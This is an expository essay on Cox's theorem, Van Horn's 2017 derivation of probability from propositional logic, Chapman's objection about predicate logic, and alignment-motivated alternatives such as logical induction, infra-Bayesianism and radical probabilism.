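Halpern's F is infinitely differentiable, so smoothness in the usual sense is not enough. Wentworth asked for something stronger, a limit on how much F can vary over a given distance, and with such a limit his argument works quite well. Suppose F never changes by more than its inputs do, as is true of multiplication between 0 and 1. If the domain includes twenty fair tosses with their usual probabilities, then for any three plausibilities of at least 1/2, the two ways of grouping them in F give results that differ by less than 0.00001. Showing that a nearly associative F is nearly multiplication on another scale would take a further proof, and Wentworth said he hadn't looked into the details.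 Still, his argument is a sensible reason not to worry about the lottery in practice.

His answer is weaker as a defence of uniqueness, because limiting how fast F changes adds another condition on the reasoner. The argument also assumes that more randomness brings more distinct plausibilities, but the three-grade system still has only three in a race with a million horses. The rule that takes the smaller of two plausibilities is already associative and never changes faster than its inputs, so adding more bits won't turn it into probability unless one also requires F to be strictly increasing.

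The questioner asked whether Jaynes's methods could then be trusted only for large problems. Wentworth said no, and added that he and many others had used them on very small data sets with sensible results. The questioner later objected that such results couldn't justify the theory unless Wentworth had an instrument for measuring plausibility. That seems too harsh, since one can check forecasts against outcomes without one. But good results show only that the methods work, not that every other method is incoherent, which is the claim people cite Cox's theorem to support.

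Another commenter claimed that Halpern had corrected his own first paper and had shown in the second how to solve the difficulties he had raised. This is about half true. Halpern retracted his charge that Cox had overlooked the gap, calling that charge a "glaring inaccuracy", but he kept the example and restated it as a theorem. The second paper gives several sets of assumptions that restore the result, though Halpern calls them all "rather strong and, arguably, not natural" in the abstract. The comment gives the false impression that he had changed his mind about how compelling the theorem is.

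The same user later asked, more bluntly, whether LessWrong was dead without Cox's theorem. Several people answered that little on the site depended on it. One of them described three ways the theorem might be wrong. Its conditions might only need strengthening, in ways that everyone would find reasonable. There might be good systems other than probability that probability could approximate as closely as one liked. Or some quite different system might work just as well for real people with real problems, which would be exciting news and require a lot of rethinking.

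The user called the suggestion to strengthen the conditions disturbing because it seemed to assume that Jaynes and Cox were right and then look for a proof. The commenter replied that it was one possibility among several, some of them bad for LessWrong, and that Cox's theorem wasn't why he had become a Bayesian. He said most Christians would not give up their faith if the ontological argument turned out to be invalid. He thought probability was worth using because no obviously better general way of measuring belief was known.

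This is a good reply for someone whose confidence in probability comes from elsewhere. But anyone who gives it concedes a lot, because they can't also use the theorem to show that all other reasoners are making a mistake. It is also reasonable to look for new conditions after a counterexample, as mathematicians do all the time. The objection has force only if the sole reason for a new condition is that it gives the desired result. It doesn't apply to strict increase, which people find attractive whether or not they have heard of Cox. Requiring F to be associative at values that no proposition has is much harder to justify independently.

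One reader was reminded of *Proofs and Refutations*, a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos about Euler's formula for solids, in which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which fits the formula, but a picture frame can have 16, 32 and 16, which gives 0. Mathematicians kept the formula, restricted it to solids without holes, and still credit Euler with it. Cox's theorem can be kept in the same way by adding a density assumption, but it then can't show that an agent who doesn't meet that assumption must be Bayesian, just as the restricted formula doesn't apply to a picture frame.

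## Van Horn's replacement theorem and the claim that probability extends logic

Fourteen years after publishing his guide to Cox's theorem, Van Horn replaced most of the theorem's conditions. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (Van Horn 2017) derives probability from four requirements that he thinks are harder to dispute. In *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, he wrote on LessWrong that the result strengthens the case for strong Bayesianism, the view that probability theory is the only correct extension of logic to uncertain reasoning of any kind.

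Each requirement takes something that is already true of propositional logic and asks that it stay true when beliefs come in degrees. A|X is again the plausibility of A given X, but X must now be a premise written in propositional logic, where before it could be any state of information. The requirements are:

1. If X and Y are logically equivalent, and A and B are equivalent given X, then A|X = B|Y.
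2. Defining a new symbol changes nothing else. If the symbol s does not occur in A, X or E, then adding "s if and only if E" to the premise leaves A|X the same.
3. Irrelevant information changes nothing. If Y is consistent and shares no symbols with A or X, then adding Y to the premise leaves A|X the same.
4. If X implies that B is true whenever A is, but not that A is true whenever B is, then A|X is strictly less than B|X.

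The second and third seem almost trivial. A woman should not become more or less confident of rain because she coins the word "foul" for "rain and wind" or learns a museum's opening hours. The fourth requires her to find "rain and wind" strictly less believable than rain, unless she knows that rain always brings wind.

Van Horn keeps only the condition about logic from his earlier list of five. He no longer assumes that plausibilities are real numbers, that they are dense, or that functions S and F exist for denials and conjunctions. He doesn't even assume that a reasoner can compare every pair of propositions.

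Van Horn does assume that a single plausibility function covers every subject and depends only on A and X. He compares it to a computer function that takes two strings of symbols as input. Everything the reasoner knows, including what the symbols mean, therefore has to go into X. He asks whether some background knowledge, such as a mere tendency of two things to go together, might be too "soft" to put into X, and leaves the question open.

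### Counting cases

Suppose a reasoner knows only "s1 or s2". There are four ways for s1 and s2 to be true or false, and the premise rules out the one in which both are false. s1 is true in two of the remaining three, so Van Horn's theorem gives it a probability of 2/3. If the premise were "exactly one of s1 and s2 is true", the probability would be 1/2.

To name the three remaining cases, let t1 mean that both s1 and s2 are true, t2 that only s1 is, and t3 that only s2 is. By the second requirement, adding these definitions to the premise doesn't change the plausibility of s1, and by the first, the reasoner can then replace s1 with "t1 or t2". The premise is now "s1 or s2" together with the three definitions. She can replace it with an equivalent premise, "exactly one of t1, t2 and t3 is true" together with definitions of s1 as "t1 or t2" and of s2 as "t1 or t3". Since s1 and s2 now occur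 only in their own definitions, the second requirement lets her delete those definitions. She is left with the plausibility of "t1 or t2" given that exactly one of t1, t2 and t3 is true.

The same steps work for any A and X. A truth assignment makes each symbol either true or false. If n truth assignments satisfy X, and m of those also satisfy A, then A|X depends only on m and n.

The third requirement implies that only the ratio of m to n matters. Suppose the reasoner adds the irrelevant premise that a die will show exactly one of its six faces. There are now eighteen cases, and s1 is true in twelve of them. The plausibility of s1 must stay the same, so "12 of 18" is as plausible as "2 of 3".

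The fourth requirement orders the ratios. For example, 2/3 and 3/4 can be written as 8 of 12 cases and 9 of 12. "One of the first eight" implies "one of the first nine", but not the reverse, so a proposition true in 2/3 of the cases is strictly less plausible than one true in 3/4. Plausibilities therefore rank exactly as the fractions m/n do and can be rescaled into them. If p of the n cases satisfy B, and m of those p also satisfy A, then m/n = p/n × m/p, which is the product rule.

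Van Horn also checks that the counting rule meets all four requirements, so the requirements don't contradict one another. Every fraction from 0 to 1 is the value of some plausibility, so density, the assumption Halpern objected to most, now follows from the theorem.

The rule is close to the classical definition of probability, which Laplace stated as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible ones, provided the cases are equally possible. Critics have long complained that "equally possible" makes the definition circular. Van Horn drops the phrase, because he defines a case as a truth assignment that satisfies the premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* introduces partial support in a similar way, as the proportion of the possible states making the premises true that also make the conclusion true.

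People can easily leave relevant information out of the premise. In a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand, one box has a gold coin in each of its two drawers, another has two silver coins, and the third has one of each. The boxes stand in a row in an unknown order. Someone opens the first drawer of the second box and finds gold. The chance of gold in the other drawer is 2/3. If the box holds two gold coins, there are four ways to arrange the other boxes and their drawers, and if it is the mixed box there are only two, so the other drawer holds gold in four of the six arrangements. If she leaves the other boxes out of the premise, she considers only whether this box holds two gold coins or one of each, and the chance seems to be 1/2.

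The theorem also bears on Shafer's example of life around Sirius. With no premise, "there is life" has probability 1/2. If the reasoner adds a symbol for planets and the premise that life needs planets, three cases remain. Life exists in one of them, so its probability is 1/3. Shafer complained about these same two numbers, but here they differ because the second depends on an added premise.

The probability keeps falling as she adds requirements. If she adds that life needs water, the probability of life falls to 1/5. With ten such requirements, each with its own symbol, it falls to 1/1,025. Van Horn could reply that someone who knows of ten requirements for life, and nothing about how often they are met, has good reason to doubt that there is any. That is reasonable, but she would be hundreds of times more confident that there is life if she hadn't thought to write the requirements down.

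### Where learning comes from

Let s1, s2, s3 and s4 mean that the first, second, third and fourth raven is black, and suppose no premise links them. After the reasoner sees three black ravens, two cases remain, and the fourth raven is black in one of them. The probability that it is black is therefore 1/2, the same as before she saw any ravens, and seeing a million black ravens first would not change it.

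The philosopher Rudolf Carnap rejected this way of assigning probabilities because a person who used it would never learn from experience. His preferred rule treated claims about different ravens as dependent on one another before any evidence came in. But claims about the first three ravens share no symbols with a claim about the fourth, so under Van Horn's third requirement they are irrelevant to it, and Carnap's rule violates that requirement. Van Horn notes the irony that his theorem singles out the rule Carnap rejected.

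He answers, following Jaynes, that Carnap left out prior information. We expect the fourth raven to be black because we already believe something about how ravens resemble each other, and that belief belongs in the premise.

In a small version of his construction, the premise is that none, some or all of the ravens on a certain island are black, and that every raven has one of two genes. Neither gene makes a raven black if "none" is right, only the first does if "some" is right, and both do if "all" is right. For four ravens there are three patterns and sixteen combinations of genes, which makes 48 cases. The fourth raven is black in 24 of them, so the probability that it is black starts at 1/2. The first three are all black in 18 cases, and the fourth is also black in 17 of those, so after three black ravens the probability rises to 17/18, or about 94%.

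Van Horn uses many more patterns, with rates of blackness spaced evenly from 0 to 1. As their number grows, the probability of a fourth black raven approaches 4/5, and the results come arbitrarily close to those of Carnap's preferred rule. He gets unequal probabilities in general the same way, using a premise that connects hidden variables to what people can observe. The most detailed cases all have equal weight, but an observable event can occur in more than half of them.

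This answers the complaint that the theorem allows only even odds. If someone wants to give rain a probability of 70%, she can suppose that the atmosphere is in exactly one of ten hidden states and that it rains in seven of them. But hardly anyone who is 70% confident of rain has ten states in mind. She would be choosing the premise to get the number, so she can't use the theorem to check whether 70% is sensible.

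She could also choose a premise that makes the next raven less likely to be black after she sees black ones. If the premise is that at most three of the four are black, the probability that the fourth is black starts at 7/15 and drops to 0 once the first three turn out to be black. Unlike Cox's theorem, Van Horn's determines the starting probabilities once the premise is complete, but people who disagreed about the probabilities can now disagree about the premise instead.

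### Worlds that nothing rules out

A LessWrong commenter asked why the fourth requirement demands "less than" rather than "less than or equal to". The strict version gives every logically possible world a probability above zero, which the commenter called a pretty strong assumption. Van Horn replied that plausibilities describe a person's information, not the external world. He asked how someone could be completely certain that a world is impossible if the premise doesn't rule it out.

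That is a good reason not to give a world zero probability, at least when there are finitely many worlds. It works less well in infinite cases, which Van Horn treats as limits of finite ones, because a possibility can then have probability 0 even though nothing rules it out. In his treatment of infinite sequences of true and false, for example, every individual sequence has probability 0. This doesn't contradict the fourth requirement, because no finite formula can pick out a single infinite sequence.

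Besides protecting unlikely worlds, the fourth requirement rules out any reasoner with a finite number of grades of belief. Van Horn points out that a reasoner with only three grades, like the woman at the races, can meet the first three requirements. She fails the fourth because, with an unlimited supply of symbols, one can write a chain of propositions as long as one likes, each strictly more plausible than the one before.

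It also excludes the ignorant person in Shafer's theory. With no evidence about whether Sirius has planets or life, she assigns zero belief to each claim and zero to its negation. But life there would require planets, which could also exist without life, so Van Horn requires her to find planets strictly more believable. She might agree that planets are at least as believable as life, but deny that extra possibilities amount to extra evidence. Someone who rejected Cox's single number can object to the fourth requirement for much the same reason.

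### "All" and "some"

David Chapman, a writer with a PhD in artificial intelligence, objects to the claim that probability theory extends logic. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, an essay on his site Meaningness, he grants that it extends propositional logic, which he says people knew long before Cox. But he thinks propositional logic is a very small part of what logicians mean by "logic".

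Propositional logic treats simple propositions as units with no internal structure. It represents "all men are mortal", "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is mortal" as three unrelated letters, so the third doesn't follow from the first two. If the first two letters are the only premises, Van Horn's counting rule gives "Socrates is mortal" a probability of 1/2.

Predicate logic, the usual logic of mathematicians, can represent the internal structure of statements. It has quantifiers, which express "all" and "some", and can nest them, as in "every vertebrate has some father". Chapman argues that probability theory cannot by itself express relationships between several objects, so it can't be a complete theory of rationality. He thinks it couldn't represent these relationships even with unlimited computing power, and he says explicitly that his objection isn't about the amount of computation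 required.

People often supply the missing logic without noticing. A statistician may write that the probability of "boojum" given "snark" is 0.4, and readers understand that this applies to any creature that is a snark (the names are Lewis Carroll's). This works as long as every word describes the same creature. It becomes risky when readers must keep several things distinct, such as a person, a cave and a monster in the cave.

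The reply *Probability Does Extend Logic* argues that Chapman is mostly criticising notation and the ambiguity of English, and that he has no specific problem whose logical conclusion lies outside the scope of probability. This may be a fair response to his snark, but it isn't fair to his argument about Socrates, since better notation for the three statements would have to include quantifiers.

In his July 2017 response, *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?*, Van Horn agreed that probability theory does not extend predicate logic and said he had thought this too obvious to mention. He wrote that Jaynes was not versed in mathematical logic and had failed to say which logic he was extending. In Van Horn's view, we use predicate logic to build mathematical models of the world and reason about their properties, and we apply probability once we have a model.

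This division of labour is sensible, but it gives up a good deal of what Jaynes claimed. He had said that the rules of probability were the only consistent rules for inference "of any kind", and working out what a model implies is a kind of inference. Chapman said that the 2017 theorem did not bear on his point about predicate logic, though he thought it looked like an interesting alternative to Cox's.

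A commenter on Van Horn's site, Bayesium Analytics, raised a different weakness, the assumption that a single number can measure how credible a claim is. They suggested looking at intuitionistic logic, in which "A or not A" is not always a theorem. Van Horn answered that his newer theorem derives the single number instead of assuming it. That is correct, but the theorem is about classical logic, and the paper does not try to cover intuitionistic logic.

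One of Chapman's own examples shows how predicate logic and probability theory work together. Suppose DNA evidence makes it 99% likely that Arthur is Edward's father and 99% likely that Harold is, with only a 1% chance that Arthur and Harold are the same individual. Chapman asks how this should change our belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father, and says that the question is outside the scope of probability theory. But probability theory does limit how likely that belief can be. Edward has two fathers if Arthur is his father, Harold is his father, and the two are different individuals. Each of these claims has at most a 1% chance of being false, so the chance that all three are true is at least 97%. If Edward is a vertebrate, the general belief can therefore have a probability of at most 3%. We need predicate logic to show that two different fathers for Edward would refute the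 general belief, and can then calculate the limit easily with probability theory.

### A prior over possible worlds

A LessWrong commenter argued that quantifiers are unnecessary because a prior over possible worlds is enough. Suppose there are ten ravens and ten crows, each black or white, which gives 2^20 possible worlds, or about a million. Every statement about these birds is true in some worlds and false in the rest, so its probability is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. If all worlds are equally likely, "all the ravens are black" has a probability of 1/1,024. Even "for every raven there is some crow of the same colour", which has one quantifier inside another, has a definite probability of about 99.8%.

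This answers Chapman for a finite world whose members we can list. If there are ten ravens, "all the ravens are black" becomes "the first is black and the second is black", and so on up to the tenth. "Some of the ravens are black" becomes the same list joined by "or". Van Horn uses this translation when he compares his system with Carnap's. It also means that the statement about Socrates is no longer a separate letter unconnected to the premise, because "all men are mortal" now includes "if Socrates is a man, he is mortal".

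Other commenters objected that nobody can have such a prior in practice, because the number of possible worlds grows very quickly once relationships are included. With twenty animals there are 400 possible claims that one is the father of another, counting absurd ones, and so more than 10^120 worlds. The defender replied that a prior can cover a huge number of possibilities and still have a short description, like one that treats all numbers between 0 and 1 alike. A critic called that a special case. Another wrote that in real applications a statistician chooses a model with a few parameters and puts a prior on those, not on states of the world. A critic said that someone who has to switch to a new small prior for each new problem is not practising strong Bayesianism.

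The same approach partly answers Chapman's worry about probabilities inside probabilities. He asks what it would mean to be 80% sure that any snark has a 40% chance of being a boojum, and what to believe about a particular snark in the other 20% of cases. One answer, suggested by Van Horn's hidden variables, is to treat the rate of boojums among snarks as another unknown fact. If the only alternative rate is 90%, the probability that the next snark is a boojum is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 50%. But the reasoner has to specify the alternative rates, and Chapman's larger point was that nobody has a general theory that lets quantifiers and probabilities nest in any order.

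The translation into "and" and "or" fails for infinitely many ravens because the formula would never end, but one can still take the limit of the probability as the number of ravens grows. If no premise links the ravens, the probability that all of them are black halves with each additional raven and approaches 0. On the island with three patterns, it approaches 1/3. Whether a general law has any chance of being true therefore depends, again, on the premise.

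Logicians have gone beyond limits of this kind. In *Can logic be combined with probability?*, Howson (2009) credits Haim Gaifman, and after him Dana Scott and Peter Krauss, with adapting the methods of modern logic in the 1960s to define what it means for probabilities to be consistent and what follows from them. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) lists desirable properties of a prior over the sentences of higher-order logic, which is stronger than the logic Chapman discusses, and proves that priors with all of them exist.

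These results make it hard to maintain that probability and quantifiers can't be combined. But they don't establish strong Bayesianism, which claims that probability is the *only* correct way to reason under uncertainty. Van Horn proved a uniqueness theorem for finite formulas without quantifiers, and proving that suitable priors exist for a richer language doesn't extend his theorem to that language.

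## Alignment research that gives up one of Cox's assumptions

Marcus Hutter and his co-authors proved that a suitable prior over the sentences of higher-order logic exists. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that this prior has no computable approximation, meaning that no program can get closer and closer to it, however long it runs. They wanted a theory of good reasoning that a program could follow, so they gave up one of Cox's conditions. Other AI alignment researchers have given up different ones.

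### A digit of pi

Someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of pi might reasonably give a probability of 0.1 to the claim that it is a 7, but the laws of probability don't allow this. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because a truth of arithmetic follows from anything, so she must be at least as confident of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, she must give it a probability of 0.

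Cox's condition that logically equivalent propositions have equal plausibility is the one that requires an agent to be certain of the results of calculations it hasn't done. Van Horn's weaker version covers only the equivalences that a truth table can show, but it has the same consequence for someone whose information describes the calculation. A computer that calculates a digit has finitely many logic gates and runs for finitely many steps. A description of what every gate does at every step is a very long formula of propositional logic, and a truth table would show that it implies the right digit. So a woman who knows the program but hasn't run it must already be certain of its output.

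The betting argument is equally strict. If she will buy or sell a ticket on 7 for $0.10, a bookmaker who has computed the digit can always take the winning side. To be safe from every such bookmaker, she would have to know every logical fact. Garrabrant and colleagues allow a bookmaker with limited computing time to win some money from her, but not to win without limit while risking only a limited amount.

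### A market in sentences

In their framework, each sentence is a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Every day the reasoner posts her probability for each sentence as its price, and she must buy and sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for instance, it might have published every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters from the axioms of arithmetic. Traders study the prices and place orders. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

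A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that fits the theorems published so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked no more than $5, and gains another $0.50 every day after that. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

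Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices, whatever process publishes the theorems. Roughly, for any one trader there are prices at which it would not trade. The program combines the traders into a single "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which this supertrader has no worthwhile trades.

Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, a sentence could be true if and only if its own price is below $0.50. At $0.49 it is true and worth $1, but at $0.50 it is false and worthless. A trader who buys below $0.50 and sells at $0.50 or above will want to trade at every price. The framework therefore requires each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

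On a given day, a logical inductor can violate even the truth-table version of Cox's condition. It might price a sentence at $0.40 and its double negation at $0.50. If such gaps kept reappearing, a trader could exploit the market by buying the first and selling the second. Each price also has to settle, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey the probability axioms and give every theorem a probability of 1.

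That limit alone is a weak guarantee, because a program could also become certain of every theorem by giving each sentence probability 0 until someone proves it and 1 afterwards. A logical inductor can become confident in theorems before they are proved. If an efficient program lists one theorem a day, the inductor's confidence in the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs arrive far later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start trusting the rest. If no efficient method can predict the digits of pi, the inductor's probability that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 10% as n grows.

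These guarantees concern the long run, so they don't ensure that the probability for the 87,653rd digit will be sensible before someone computes it. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing power, may converge extremely slowly, and doesn't select which questions to work on.

Some later work starts from these limitations. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) discusses logical induction alongside the "boundedly rational inductive agent", which gives each decision to the trader that bids the most for it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) considers programs that can read each other's source code. The action of one such program, FairBot, depends on whether it can prove a certain statement about its opponent within a fixed budget, so an almost finished proof has no effect. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability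 to "my opponent will cooperate" while the search for a proof continues. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models against bettors with limited computing power, whereas earlier researchers had used Dutch books only to measure how incoherent the models were.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Logical induction still gives each sentence one number. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented infra-Bayesianism, which replaces the single probability distribution with a set of distributions. They were trying to solve the problem that a Bayesian learner can go badly wrong if her prior gives the truth zero probability.

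Brittany Gelb, who wrote a newer introduction to the theory, illustrates the problem in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* with the example of a coin. An agent assumes that the tosses are independent and that the coin has some fixed bias, with every bias equally likely. In fact the coin gives 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. After 31 tosses the agent has seen 21 heads, so it gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3, but the next 32 tosses are all tails. After those tosses it gives tails a probability of about 2/3, but the next 64 are all heads, and it keeps making the same kind of error however much data it gets.

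One could add the doubling pattern to this agent's prior, but Gelb thinks the problem is general. An agent can't perfectly model a world that contains the agent itself, or other agents that model it in turn.

A commenter doubted that learning requires such a model. Suppose a learner must find out which of two rules is being used to label networks of points. The first rule gives the size of the largest group whose members are all connected to each other, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no connections between its members. Both numbers are very hard to compute for a large network, but the learner can identify the rule by asking for the label of a network of 100 points that are all connected to each other. The first rule gives 100 and the second gives 1. Someone replied that such cases are contrived, and that any hypothesis class people could write down and a machine could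 feasibly learn probably doesn't contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though it makes the problem a practical limit on learning about the real world rather than a limit on all learning.

Kosoy and Appel's solution is to let a hypothesis leave some things unpredicted. In one example from their *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a hypothesis recommends one action in each situation. It predicts only that, if the agent takes that action, its reward plus a score for the next situation will average at least a certain amount. The set of all probability distributions that fit this prediction represents the hypothesis. The agent rates each option by its lowest expected value over the set and picks the highest-rated one.

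Gelb uses a bet to show how this differs from Bayesian choice. There are two independent yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, chooses which one to ask. A right answer wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the player may refuse to bet. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has at least an even chance on whichever question he hears, so he expects to gain at least $0.05 and bets. But if Bob would get either question wrong, Omega asks him one that he will get wrong. He wins only if he would have answered both correctly, which has a probability of 1/4, so he loses $0.475 a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way in which Omega's choice might depend on the answers. Any way of betting has a negative expected value in the worst case, while refusing is worth 0, so she refuses.

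Gelb calls this a Dutch book, but Bob still wins a quarter of the rounds, so it isn't a sure loss in the usual sense. A Bayesian who suspected what Omega was doing could also refuse. Gelb replies that such a Bayesian would have to believe in an odd causal structure. That structure doesn't seem so odd if Omega really can predict him, but he would need a hypothesis about Omega good enough to warn him, which Ingrid does not need.

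### What the worst case guarantees

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the guarantee a precise form. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. The true hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions for each arm, and in every round an adversary may choose any distribution from the set. An arm's value is its lowest expected reward over its set. If V* is the value of the best arm, the learner's regret after T rounds is

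R = T × V* − (expected total reward).

Suppose one arm's average reward is between 0.4 and 0.9, depending on the adversary, and the other's is between 0.5 and 0.6. Then V* is 0.5, the average reward per round that a learner who knew the true hypothesis, but not what the adversary would do, could guarantee herself by always choosing the second arm. The theorem guarantees that a learner who doesn't know the true hypothesis at the start does almost as well. Her regret grows roughly as the square root of T. Ignoring constants, her average regret per round is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. No learner can improve on this rate by much.

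A simpler learner, with a somewhat weaker guarantee, keeps a guess about which average outcomes each arm can produce. If the guess includes no outcomes for some arm, the learner picks that arm. Otherwise it picks the arm whose worst guessed outcome is best. It plays the chosen arm for a block of rounds (10,000 if there are a million rounds in total) and averages the results to reduce noise. If the average falls outside the guess, the learner widens the guess. The guess starts out too narrow, which makes the arms look better than they are, so the learner tries them.

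This guarantee applies even to an agent that can't describe its whole environment, but it can be weak. If the first arm happened to give a reward of 0.9 in every round, the learner could choose the second arm every time and still have no regret. A hypothesis that allowed every outcome would guarantee only the worst one. The theorem also assumes that one of the partial hypotheses is true. Kosoy and Pathak's efficient method covers a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear. They prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists for them.

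### Statements that are roughly true

Kosoy and Appel still assume that an event either happens or doesn't. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo questions that assumption because he thinks truth comes in degrees. For example, the claim that there is a grocery store 500 metres from someone's house is probably approximately true but not exactly true. Truth can also depend on context, since the water in an eggplant makes "There is water in the refrigerator" true, but not if the speaker is thirsty.

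If statements can be mostly true, ordinary deduction becomes unreliable. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and every point on a sphere's surface is the same distance from its centre. Together these seem to imply that every point on the Earth's surface is the same distance from the Earth's centre, which is false because the Earth has mountains. Ngo concludes that we should judge whole models rather than separate statements. A spherical model of the Earth is closer to the truth than a flat one, and is useful to astronomers but not to someone who wants to go skiing.

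He also complains that Bayesians have little to say about how to build models. In Bayesian terms, one bit of evidence rules out half of the possibilities. He argues that if every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed a single bit towards uniting quantum theory with general relativity, physicists would have united them long ago. He thinks most of the work is inventing theories to compare. He would use Bayesian methods only when all the relevant hypotheses are already available and exactly one is exactly true.

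One commenter agreed that models are important but thought degrees of truth were the wrong remedy. The error in "500 metres" is a number of metres, not a degree of falsehood. When a word has several meanings, a Bayesian can assign probabilities to what the speaker meant.

Ngo answered that often there is no meaning to discover. A friend might predict that humanity will be extinct in 100 years without ever having considered whether that includes a future where people have uploaded their minds to computers, or changed their genes until they are a new species. Then nothing determines whether those futures count as extinction. The commenter replied that a Bayesian's variables can stay uncertain even when she knows every physical fact. In a simple model of a gas, for example, knowing the speed of every particle leaves a little uncertainty about the temperature.

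This reply keeps the mathematics valid, since the rules of probability work for any variable that the model treats as having a definite value. But "true" then means true within the model, which leaves open Ngo's question of how well the model fits the world. Ngo admits that he can't say what it means for a model to be 80% true. Unlike Garrabrant or Kosoy, he has no system with a guarantee to compare with probability.

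Another commenter defended degrees of truth with the sentence "This sentence is false", which can't be either true or false. If the truth value of "X is false" is 1 minus that of X, the sentence can consistently have the value 1/2. Allowing only three values doesn't work in general, because "This sentence is either false or 1/2" can't consistently have any of them. The solution, which goes back to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, is to allow every value from 0 to 1 and require truth values to depend on each other continuously. Logical inductors handle sentences about their own prices the same way, although their values are probabilities rather than degrees of truth. The first commenter accepted that self-reference requires something like this, but expected the result to look basically Bayesian.

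### Changing one's mind without conditioning

Radical probabilism, by contrast, breaks none of Cox's conditions. Its followers accept that beliefs at any one time should obey the probability axioms, and reject only the rule that people must change them by conditioning. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who developed the view, had in mind cases like that of a woman who thinks a sofa is equally likely to be green or blue, looks at it in a dim room, and becomes 70% confident that it is green. As *Superconditioning* (2024) explains, conditioning requires a proposition that fully captures what she learned, and she may not have one.

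A defender of conditioning can say that the agent should condition on "the sofa looked greenish to me" or, if it is a robot, on the exact signal from its camera. But the robot then needs a probability for every possible signal given every possible state of the sofa, the light and the camera. This also doesn't help with the pi example, because someone who works out a digit changes her mind without observing anything outside her own calculation.

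In a talk, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski presented radical probabilism as a lesson of logical induction that he wished the whole LessWrong community had learned. A logical inductor's probabilities change as it computes, without any new observation to condition on, much as Einstein's did when he reasoned about Mercury.

According to Ngo, radical probabilists' main restriction on changes of mind is that each probability must eventually settle down, because otherwise a bookmaker could profit from its endless swings. They can avoid the Dutch book against the statistician who adopted whichever model of a coin fitted best, because that Dutch book works only if the bookmaker can foresee how she will change her mind.

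One can always redescribe such a change as conditioning. For example, we can invent a signal that has a probability of 0.7 if the sofa is green and 0.3 if it is blue. Conditioning on this signal raises the woman's probability that the sofa is green from 50% to 70%. Demski finds this version, known as virtual evidence, more intuitive than an unexplained jump to a new probability. But with finitely many possibilities, an invented signal can produce any change that doesn't raise a probability from zero, so the rule of conditioning forbids almost nothing if any invented signal is allowed.

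### Are these systems approximations?

Yudkowsky could reply that such systems are just ways for limited machines to approximate an ideal Bayesian. *Against strong bayesianism* criticises this position, which holds that the Bayesian ideal should shape how we think about less capable agents. It also argues that when the ideal seems to help real people, they rely mostly on their intuitions to apply it.

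The reply fits logical induction best, since its prices end up obeying the probability axioms. But closeness to the ideal is a poor test of a reasoner who hasn't finished thinking. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. The ideal reasoner gives that a probability of 1, so someone who says 0.9 on a whim is closer to the ideal than someone who says 0.1. Over many digits, though, saying 0.9 does worse. If a tenth of them are 7s, always saying 0.1 gives an average squared error of 0.09, and always saying 0.9 gives 0.73. That is a good reason to prefer 0.1, but it comes from measuring accuracy, which plays no part in Cox's theorem.

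One might want a reasoner to become certain of a true general law once it has seen all the instances, to avoid certainty about anything it can't prove or disprove, and to be at least weakly coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof that no program can approximate beliefs with all three properties. They give up the first in their own algorithm, but Cox's theorem doesn't determine which one a designer should give up.

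Infra-Bayesianism is more general than the supposed Bayesian ideal. An ordinary Bayesian is the special case where each hypothesis contains a single distribution. A defender of the ideal could still say that an agent with unlimited computing power would never need the extra generality, because it could put every possible world in its prior.

It is hard to say which prior two ideal Bayesians should hold about each other, because a strategy that does well against everything in a class may not belong to that class. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. If Alice's strategy does belong, Bob may need one from outside the class to do well against her, and then Alice's assumption about him is false. Enlarging the class to include his strategy may not help, because doing well against the larger class may take yet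 another strategy. Researchers have made some progress, but nobody has found a general and natural class that contains its own best learners.

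## AIXI and the textbook case for probability in AI

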